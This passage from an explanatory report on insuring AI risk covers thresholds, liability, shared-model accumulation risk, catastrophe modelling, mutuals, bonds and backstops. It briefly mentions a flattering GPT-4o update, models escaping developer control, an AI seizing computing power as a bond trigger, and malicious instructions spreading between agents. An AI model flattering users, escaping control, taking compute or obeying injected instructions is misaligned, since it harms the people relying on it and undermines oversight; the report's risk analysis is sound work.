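| OpenAI's High and Critical | Abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Helping people make known or novel chemical or biological weapons | None |
| EU code of practice | Developers set their own levels | No common figure |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | "Foreseeable and material", with no figure |
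| Anthropic's draft bill | The same harm as SB 53 | Foreseeable and near-term, with no figure |

None of these includes a numerical probability, so none is a complete risk threshold that an insurer could compare with its own estimate. They also have little to do with the claims insurers have seen. The law firm Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement exceeded that amount, but the draft bill covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control.

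### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They argue that AI developers should use a figure like this to set their capability thresholds. A developer or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI capability to harm, and look for the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high.

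Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables a $1 billion cyberattack, and that 20 criminal groups would each try once a year. With a weaker model, each group has a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the total risk is about 1 in 50,000 per year. With a stronger model, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the total rises to about 1 in 5,000. The capability threshold therefore lies between the two models, and the developer may release the stronger one only with safeguards that stop at least half the attempts.

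If there are really 200 groups, even the weaker model is over the limit, and the stronger one needs safeguards that stop 95% of attempts. The insurer's expected loss from the stronger model without safeguards would also rise from $200,000 to $2 million. The number of attackers was among the things experts disagreed about most in the SaferAI studies. So an insurer would get most of what it needs from the risk model, and could use it even if nobody agreed on the 1 in 10,000 limit.

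Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are still unreliable, so they recommend that companies make decisions mainly by capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. They also worry that a fixed risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. An insurer has less reason to accept a low estimate because it pays the claims, unless it is competing with another insurer for the customer.

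Another mismatch is that Koessler and colleagues would usually measure the extra risk that AI adds to an existing danger such as cybercrime, while an insurer has to price the claims that will be made against its customer, whether or not the attack would have happened anyway. It is also unclear whether the baseline for measuring extra risk should include rival AI systems. If it does, and five developers release similar models, each can argue that criminals would have used one of the other four, so its own model adds almost no risk.

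Official limits also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, set by British authorities for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, set by Swiss authorities for fixed installations and tunnels. Insurers have covered industry in both countries, so they did not need society to settle on one level of acceptable risk. They also covered nuclear plants for decades before American regulators set safety goals.

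Regulators often set two risk limits. They forbid activities above the upper limit. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Underwriters similarly refuse the worst applicants, impose conditions on the doubtful ones and offer the rest ordinary terms.

### Thresholds as contract terms

An insurer and its customer can write a threshold into a policy in several ways. The wording below is invented.

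| Use | Example | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of cover | Cover starts once an evaluator confirms that the agent cannot pay out more than $10,000 without approval | The insurer and the customer |
| Promise by the policyholder | The customer will not switch to a model that its developer rates Critical | The insurer and the customer |
| Boundary of an exclusion | The policy does not cover incidents that cause more than $1 billion of damage | Every insurer and reinsurer sharing the loss |
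| Trigger for a new price | The premium rises 20% if the developer moves the model to a higher level | The insurer and the customer, within the limits of state law |
| Trigger for payment | The policy pays if a court orders the developer to suspend the model | The insurer and the customer |

Trout lists conditions of cover among the tools insurers use to make customers more careful. The threshold can be specific to one customer, like the $10,000 payment limit. It need not appear in any company's safety framework, and an underwriter can check it much more easily than whether a model could help make a weapon.

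A promise about the developer's rating is riskier for the customer, which doesn't control the rating. A retailer could fall into breach overnight if the developer of its AI model moved that model up a level. The consequences depend on the law that governs the policy. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, breaking such a promise, called a warranty, generally suspends cover until the customer fixes the breach. Previously, a breach could end the insurer's obligations for good. A careful customer would ask for a grace period to change models.

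An insurer can exclude disasters above a certain size without estimating their probability, but a small difference in total damage can then decide whether it pays anything. Suppose a $50 million policy excludes incidents that cause more than $1 billion of damage. The insurer may owe the full $50 million if the damage totals $990 million, but nothing if it totals $1.01 billion. The total may take years to establish, and the two sides could also argue about whether a series of attacks was one incident, as insurers did over the Twin Towers.

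Differences between contracts matter most for exclusions. If an insurer excludes only Critical models while its reinsurer also excludes High ones, the insurer will have to pay a claim over a High model without reinsurance. Trout and colleagues want the Lloyd's Market Association and the Insurance Services Office to publish standard wording for AI definitions, exclusions and triggers, and they want reinsurers to encourage its use. Shared wording would prevent many of these gaps without an agreement on how much risk society should accept.

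A threshold is a convenient trigger for raising the premium because the insurer can often learn from a public announcement that a model has crossed it, without paying for another test. But the prospect of a higher premium gives the developer a reason to delay the announcement. It would be better to tie the increase to missing safeguards, so that a developer that promptly announced a dangerous capability and controlled it would pay no more.

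A payment trigger needs to be a number or event that both parties can check, such as the accuracy level in Munich Re's aiSure or the size of an earthquake in a catastrophe bond. Reaching a new capability level is a less suitable trigger because it doesn't necessarily cost anyone money. It can cost the developer something, though. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as having "a real competitive cost". An insurer could in principle cover that cost, much as some insurers cover product recalls, but OpenAI decides for itself when to pause. A court order would be a safer trigger because the developer could not collect simply by changing its own capability rating.

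### When the threshold becomes law

A threshold in an insurance policy binds only the insurer and the policyholder, but a threshold in a statute can change what courts expect of every developer. To win an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident, while in others it is only evidence of negligence. Following the law usually helps a developer's defense but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

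Suppose a developer has a 1% chance per year of an incident that causes $200 million of damage, and a 20% chance of being held liable in court if it happens. Legislators then require extra safeguards for any model above a certain capability, and the safeguards halve the chance of the incident. The figures below are invented and ignore legal costs.

| Situation | Chance of the incident | Chance of being held liable | Expected liability |
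|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1% | 20% | $400,000 |
| The developer ignores the law | 1% | 70% | $1.4 million |
| It complies but can still be sued on the same terms | 0.5% | 20% | $200,000 |
| It complies, and compliance is a complete defence | 0.5% | 0% | $0 |

A capability benchmark would give the same score in every row, because the model is the same. But a developer that ignores the law has seven times the expected liability of one that complies without getting special protection. The insurer therefore needs to know what the law requires and whether its customer is complying.

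Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours the third arrangement. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under his November 2026 proposals, safety rules would add to existing liability law, and companies could be liable even if they complied. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a statement by the company's head of federal affairs that its draft bill also preserves the role of state common law on liability. So a developer could still lose a lawsuit over a model that was not dangerous enough for the government to block, and would still need insurance.

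The fines in SB 53 would matter much less to an insurer than the risk that a plaintiff might use a breach of the law to win a much larger award. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the law limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

A numerical risk threshold could also hurt a developer in court. If the company had written down a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident and gone ahead, the victims' lawyers could use the document to show that it had foreseen the danger. This may be one reason companies prefer to publish descriptions of what their models can do. An insurer that wants its customers to estimate their risks honestly would have to accept that the estimates may make some claims harder to defend.

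### Whether the whole industry should use the same thresholds

Common thresholds would let an underwriter compare developers without translating each company's levels. They could also prevent competition from weakening safety requirements. OpenAI argues that without shared standards, more careful developers are at a disadvantage, and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants legislation to stop companies from training or deploying more capable systems unless they meet corresponding safety standards.

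Insurers have a similar problem, since a customer that dislikes one insurer's requirements can go to another. But competition should not eliminate a requirement that saves the insurer more in claims than it costs the customer. If a safeguard costs the customer $50,000 a year and prevents $80,000 of claims, the insurer can require it, cut the premium by $60,000 and leave both sides better off. A rival that doesn't require it can win the customer only by underestimating the risk or accepting a loss. The argument for common requirements is much stronger for the $5 billion accident above, where the insurer saves too little to offer a worthwhile discount.

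Reinsurers could impose common requirements without waiting for legislation. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers encourage insurers to recognise certain standards, possibly as a minimum for cover. They would need to do so without breaching antitrust law. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court allowed antitrust claims to proceed against insurers and reinsurers accused of acting together to narrow standard liability policies.

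Developers' existing capability levels are a poor basis for a common standard. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Another company would have to measure against its own researchers and baseline, so the same model could be High at one company and not at another.

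Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more uniform measure in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it processes in tokens (words or parts of words). The usual formula is:

log-perplexity = −average of log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity level that none will go below until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Lower perplexity means better predictions. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test data, and a later model began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. If these scores are natural logarithms of perplexity, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

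He acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers use different test data, and OpenAI's comes from its own internal code. Perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't specify the monitoring milestone or who would verify it. If an independent body held the test data, two parties could still write a perplexity figure into a contract. But that figure would not give them the probability or cost of a claim, and it would be the same whether or not an agent could move money.

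Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026 it was rewriting the document again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An insurance policy that cited the framework "as amended" would let OpenAI change the contract by editing its own document. Citing the 2025 version would avoid that, but OpenAI might stop testing its models against the old definitions. The parties would do better to copy the definition into the contract and name somebody to test the models against it.

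Even a stable definition can be hard to apply. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a preliminary assessment and notes that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. OpenAI classified it on 1 September, after more tests, in *Path to Astra* (2026). If OpenAI's insurer had excluded losses from "Critical" models, and Astra had caused a loss on 20 August, OpenAI and the insurer could each have made a reasonable case about whether the exclusion applied.

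OpenAI's policy is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company cannot rule it out. This makes sense for safety, but a high rating may then reflect a lack of evidence as much as a measured ability. A rival that waited for proof could give an equally capable model a lower rating, and an insurer that priced by the rating would charge the more cautious company more. For their ratings to be comparable, developers would have to agree on both the threshold and how sure they must be before declaring that a model has reached it.

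## Losses that hit many policies at once, and catastrophes

A retailer's AI agent can pass every test its insurer sets and still cause a claim a month later because the developer has changed the underlying model. If thousands of other businesses use the same model, they may all claim at once. Testing each customer's system separately does little to help an insurer price this risk, because even clean results from 10,000 systems built on one model would not reveal a fault that the developer introduced the following week.

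Conventional software has already failed this way. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which Microsoft estimated had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows. Airlines still cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, so a supplier's market share can be a poor guide to the damage it can cause. An inspector who had checked any of those computers the day before would have found nothing wrong. CSIS uses the outage to illustrate what a defect in a shared AI model could do.

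A faulty AI model would be easier to repair than the crashed computers, many of which technicians had to fix by hand. Most businesses reach an AI model over the internet, so its developer can restore the old version for everybody at once. But the fault would be harder to notice than a crash, because a model that has started approving bad refunds appears to be working normally.

### How much depends on the same suppliers

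Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of business deployments. If they split that 80% evenly, each would have about 27% of the market. A fault at one provider would not necessarily hit all of its customers, because each provider runs several families of models that tend to fail in different ways. Trout and colleagues add that most companies building AI applications keep a backup with another provider.

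A backup helps most when a model stops responding, because the software can detect that and switch, but it doesn't help when the model gives plausible wrong answers that the software can't detect. Backups could also spread an outage if thousands of businesses moved to the same second provider at once and overloaded it.

Customers share other things besides providers. The table lists the sources of accumulation risk from Trout and colleagues, with an assessment of whether testing one customer's system would reveal each one.

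| Shared cause | Example | Would a test of one customer's system find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A change to a foundation model | OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 | Only if somebody retests after the change |
| A flaw in a popular application | A weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce that could leak customer records | Yes, if the testers try the right attack |
| An attack that works on many models | A malicious instruction that agents pass to one another | Partly, if the testers know the attack |
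| A cloud failure | An outage at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which supply about 60% of cloud computing | No, but a list of the customer's suppliers would show the exposure |
| A change in the law | A court ruling that makes all deployers liable for a kind of error | No |
| Agents reacting to each other | Trading programs that set off a sudden market crash | No, because it takes many agents to produce the failure |

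Researchers found most of the flaws in the first three rows by looking for them, and none of them has yet caused a major insured loss. Trout and colleagues also point out that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden weakness may not last long enough to produce decades of claims the way asbestos did.

### The cost of one shared fault

A hypothetical insurer has sold 10,000 policies with limits of $1 million each. There is a 0.5% chance per year that a single fault causes full losses on 30% of them. The expected annual loss is 0.5% × 30% × $1 million, or $1,500 per policy. But if the fault occurs, 3,000 customers claim $1 million each and the insurer owes $3 billion. If this were its only business, it would need to have that $3 billion available every year. At 10% a year, the capital would cost $300 million, or $30,000 per policy, 20 times the expected loss.

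If the same policies each had an independent 0.15% chance of a full loss, the expected loss per policy would still be $1,500. The insurer would expect about 15 claims a year and seldom get more than 25. Capital for a bad year would cost roughly $100 per policy. Tests of individual systems can establish the $1,500 expected loss, but the capital charge could be $100 or $30,000, depending on how many customers would fail together.

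An insurer can bring the $30,000 down in several ways, shown here one at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of the event to the insurer | Expected loss per policy | Annual cost of capital per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | $1,500 | $30,000 |
| Capital already held for unrelated risks can meet 80% of the loss | $3 billion | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| The limit is $100,000 | $300 million | $150 | $3,000 |
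| The insurer pays at most $300 million in total for any one fault | $300 million | $150 | $3,000 |
| The developer releases updates gradually and catches the fault after it has reached a tenth of the customers | $300 million | $150 | $3,000 |
| The policy excludes faults in the foundation model | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Reinsurers can cover events that cause many losses at once because they also cover unrelated risks. A hurricane can damage thousands of insured buildings in a day, but the capital that backs policies for storms in Florida can also back policies for earthquakes in Japan. Reinsurers could add AI faults to that mix. CSIS argues that reinsurance can't spread AI losses because policies exposed to the same model amount to one large customer, but that describes a reinsurer that covers nothing but AI. An AI disaster might, however, coincide with losses on insurers' investments. Trout and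 colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the American stock market's returns since ChatGPT appeared. Property insurers hold far more bonds than shares, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

The exclusion costs the insurer least but is worst for the customers, who would bear the whole $3 billion and could recover little of it from a developer whose contracts cap its liability. With a cap on the insurer's total payment, the customers would still be paid something, but each of the 3,000 would get $100,000 instead of $1 million. A customer would not know how much its policy would pay until it knew how many others had claimed.

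Gradual release is the only change in the table that reduces the damage itself. An underwriter can ask a provider how it releases updates and how quickly it can withdraw them, and the answers may be more useful than a benchmark score. But the provider is usually not the insurer's customer, so a single insurer has little power to demand a change.

Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions and low limits. This may be right for the new AI policies, but it is less convincing for silent cover, because insurers set its limits with other risks in mind.

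### Building a catastrophe model

Insurers use catastrophe models to help decide how much capital to set aside for hurricanes. The models simulate thousands of possible years of storms and add up the claims in each. A model for AI would need to do the same with AI incidents.

| Part of the model | What it has to contain | Where the information could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | A description of each event, how it spreads and how long it lasts | Past incidents, red teaming, imagination |
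| Exposure map | Which policyholders depend on which provider, model version, cloud and tools | Questionnaires, and usage records from providers |
| Frequency | The annual chance of each event | Records for outages, mostly expert judgement for the rest |
| Damage | The share of exposed customers that suffer a loss, and its cost | Similar losses without AI, tests of backups, expert judgement |
| Policy terms | Limits, deductibles and exclusions | The insurer's own files |

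The exposure map doesn't require any test of AI ability, but Trout and colleagues report that nobody systematically tracks the information it would contain. The map would also have to include indirect dependence on AI. For example, a shop that uses no AI may still lose a week's sales if its payment company's AI agents fail.

Test results matter most for events that spread. Suppose each infected agent sends a malicious instruction to 10 others. If 5% of the recipients obey, each infection causes half a new one on average, and the attack dies out after infecting about two agents in total for each one the attacker infected directly. If 15% obey, each infection causes an average of 1.5 new ones, and the attack keeps growing until somebody stops it or it runs out of agents to infect. A test that could tell 5% from 15% would therefore help show whether such an attack would be a nuisance or a catastrophe.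 The tester would have to measure how agents respond to messages from other agents, which ordinary capability benchmarks don't do.

Capability evidence also informs estimates of how often criminals will attack. Trout and colleagues use the example of Anthropic's Mythos to show that a new model can change every insurer's risk just by being more capable, even if it has no flaws. But a modeller would still need expert judgement, as the SaferAI studies did, to estimate how many criminals will obtain a similar model.

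Small differences between experts can have a large effect on capital. An insurer's model might contain these three invented events:

| Event | Annual chance | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| A major provider is offline for three days | 5% | $200 million |
| A bad update goes unnoticed for two weeks | 1% | $1 billion |
| A malicious instruction spreads between agents | 0.3% | $4 billion |

The expected loss is $10 million + $10 million + $12 million, or $32 million a year. Insurers often hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-250-year loss, the amount that claims have a 0.4% chance of reaching in any year. Here that is about $1 billion, because the $4 billion event is slightly too rare to count. If the experts put that event's chance at 0.5% instead of 0.3%, the expected loss rises only to $40 million, but the 1-in-250-year loss, and so the capital needed, rises to $4 billion. No evaluation could tell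 0.3% from 0.5% for an event that has never happened. A sensible insurer would hold some capital against the $4 billion event in either case.

### The models available in 2026

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues were still urging modelling firms, universities and regulators to begin work on AI catastrophe scenarios. One co-author works at Moody's, which sells catastrophe models and would profit from more demand for them, but he is also well placed to know what the market lacks. A committee of the British House of Commons has made a similar call. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full-time.

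Existing cyber models cover part of the problem. Insurers have modelled cloud outages for years, and Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have published cyber scenarios with estimated losses. An insurer could adapt a cloud-outage model to an AI provider that goes offline, but would need a new model for a provider that stays online and gives wrong answers.

The US Treasury already runs an exercise that could help. Since 2017 it has required all but the smallest insurers in its terrorism programme to submit data each year, and in recent years they have also had to estimate their losses from an imagined attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns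 within a week. Insurers work out how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that military-style war games already produce alarming stories about AI, but seldom a systematic estimate of what the events in them would cost. Insurers have the staff to produce such estimates and are used to doing so. More than 700 insurers took part in the Treasury's exercise in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023. The government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year running the whole terrorism programme.

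The Treasury's question is what an event would cost if it happened. An insurer can answer that without estimating how likely the event is, which is the hardest input. The answer would be enough to show an insurer that it had sold too many policies that depend on one provider, but not to set a premium. Answers would be rough at first, because an insurer knows how many buildings it covers near a Virginia data centre but often doesn't know which of its customers use Claude. Having to answer every year might persuade it to find out.

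Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and could trigger other catastrophes, while the Treasury's scenarios are narrow and specific. They still expect much of the work to apply to AI, because a bioweapon or a large cyberattack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already estimate, whether or not AI was involved.

### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that private insurers can't bear losses above about $50 billion. Most private insurers survived Hurricane Katrina, which cost them more than that in today's money, but they had spent years building up capital and models for hurricanes. They have built up neither for AI. Trout and colleagues also suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output if businesses stopped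 using AI and insurers withdrew.

Leung and colleagues advise judging any scheme for such losses by which obstacle to insurance it removes, not just by how much it resembles an earlier scheme. Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government backstops all provide money for large losses, but the measurements they require are very different.

#### Mutuals owned by developers

AI developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. They would pay into a common fund or promise to pay after an accident. Five developers that each promised $2 billion could cover a $10 billion loss, which is far more insurance than any of them can buy now. The model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by nuclear power companies.

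In a mutual, engineers from the industry would do the measuring, which they are better placed to do, and each member would have a financial reason to want the others inspected. Trout thinks a single specialist mutual covering a few large developers would do the most to make them safer, but he doesn't expect one to form by itself. He wants legislators to require catastrophe cover and to forbid developers from meeting the requirement with captives, which would leave each developer relying on its own money.

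The members would still have to agree on what each should pay. If they paid equal shares, careful developers would subsidise careless ones. To set shares by risk, the mutual would need to compare models that rival companies want to keep secret, so it would need its own staff and strict confidentiality rules. A catastrophe could also weaken every member just as the mutual asked for money, for example if governments suspended similar models at all five companies. Paying in advance would avoid this, but somebody would then have to bear the annual cost of the capital.

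#### Catastrophe bonds tied to a safety index

A catastrophe bond raises the money from investors, who put cash into a fund and receive interest from the developer. If a specified disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of that cash, which goes towards the damage. The whole sum is already in the fund, so the payout doesn't depend on whether the investors can pay later.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests pricing such bonds like this:

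annual payment rate = expected loss rate × (1 + risk multiple)

The proposal assumes that investors will lose an average of 2% of their money a year. It uses a risk multiple of four to six, compared with the two to five typical of past catastrophe bonds, because AI is new and hard to model. A developer would pay 10% to 14% of the amount insured each year. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most 1% of a $50 billion loss. Even the $3 billion to $5 billion of cover hoped for in the proposal within years would be no more than a tenth of that loss.

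Each developer's rate would also depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a score for the developer's safety practices. This increases the need for measurement. Independent assessors would have to produce the index, developers would have to publish more about their risks, and investors who know little about AI would have to trust the result. The 2% is an estimate with no claims record to support it.

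The reward for a good score would be small at first. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if the index cut its rate from 14% to 10%. AI Frontiers says leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so $4 million is unlikely to change their plans.

The bond also needs a trigger for payment. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a directly observable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power, would be quick, but the event might happen without harming anybody, or a disaster might happen without the event. Paying when AI losses across the industry pass a set total would avoid arguments about which company was to blame, but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

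AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might also refuse to buy them because they couldn't understand the contract, or because a disaster would reduce the value of their AI shares at the same time. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices will reveal much while developers know far more than investors do. They note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

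#### Government backstops

A government can promise to pay losses above a set amount, as the United States does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a backstop for AI but wait for loss data before setting the amounts. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, and a fund paid for by the AI industry would cover further losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars. The government would pay only for losses above that.

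With a government backstop, private insurers no longer pay for the largest losses, so they don't need to measure them. The government needs to measure them instead if it wants to charge a fair price or set sensible safety conditions. It could promise to pay without measuring anything, but taxpayers would then bear a risk of unknown size. The government may be able to get better information than any insurer, because its agencies run classified tests of how much models could help someone build a weapon. Trout and colleagues suggest that it share summary scores from those tests with insurers.

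The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies are already paying some AI claims and a specialist market is likely to grow as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. This is wrong, because a promise to cover $100 billion with a 0.1% chance of being needed each year is worth about $100 million a year, even in years when nothing happens. Developers who get that promise free also have less reason to prevent a disaster.

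The law would have to define what the government would cover. Officials can easily tell whether a nuclear accident has happened and at which plant, but a faulty AI model could cause thousands of separate losses at companies with no common regulator, some of which would have happened anyway. CSIS wants the law to specify the kind of failure, how large the total loss must be, and which official decides whether an event qualifies. The terrorism programme shows that the choice of official matters, since the Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism under the law.

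### Whether a crude price is better than none

For catastrophes, insurers may never have evaluations good enough to tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one. Trout argues for charging developers a crude price anyway, based on a distinction from the economics of accidents between how much of a risky activity people do and how carefully they do it. For example, an insurer that can't observe how carefully people drive can still charge them by the mile, and some will drive less.

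The same could work for AI if catastrophes become more likely as people use it more. Suppose a developer's model carries out 100 billion tasks a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. The expected damage is $500 million a year, or $5 for every 1,000 tasks. A developer that would go bankrupt long before paying $50 billion has little reason to count most of that cost, so it will sell a service that earns $3 per 1,000 tasks. A premium of $5 per 1,000 tasks would make that service unprofitable. To set the premium, the insurer would need a rough estimate of the average risk, but not a test that ranks developers.

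This argument depends on the developer buying enough insurance. With $300 million of cover, the insurer's expected loss would be only $3 million a year, or 3 cents per 1,000 tasks. The cost of capital, at 10%, would add $30 million a year, but it depends on the policy limit and not on how much people use the model. If the insurer charged that as a fixed fee, only the 3 cents would discourage extra use.

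Usage may also be a poor basis for premiums. Doubling the number of customer-service conversations probably doesn't double the chance that somebody uses the model to make a weapon. A premium based on customers' usage wouldn't have reflected the risk of the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. An insurer could also charge for the computing power used in training and testing, but a developer might then run fewer safety tests to save money.

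The strongest objection to pricing by usage alone is that it doesn't reward care. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of the catastrophe would prevent $250 million of expected damage, but a developer that installed it would pay the same premium as before. Cyber insurance priced on revenue had the same weakness. Moral hazard may even make the developer less careful.

Trout accepts that insurance makes customers safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because a developer's own customers put less pressure on it to prevent them. He favors the compulsory specialist mutual, which could charge by usage from its first day. But to reward a developer for the $50 million safeguard, the mutual would have to inspect it and estimate how much it reduced the risk.
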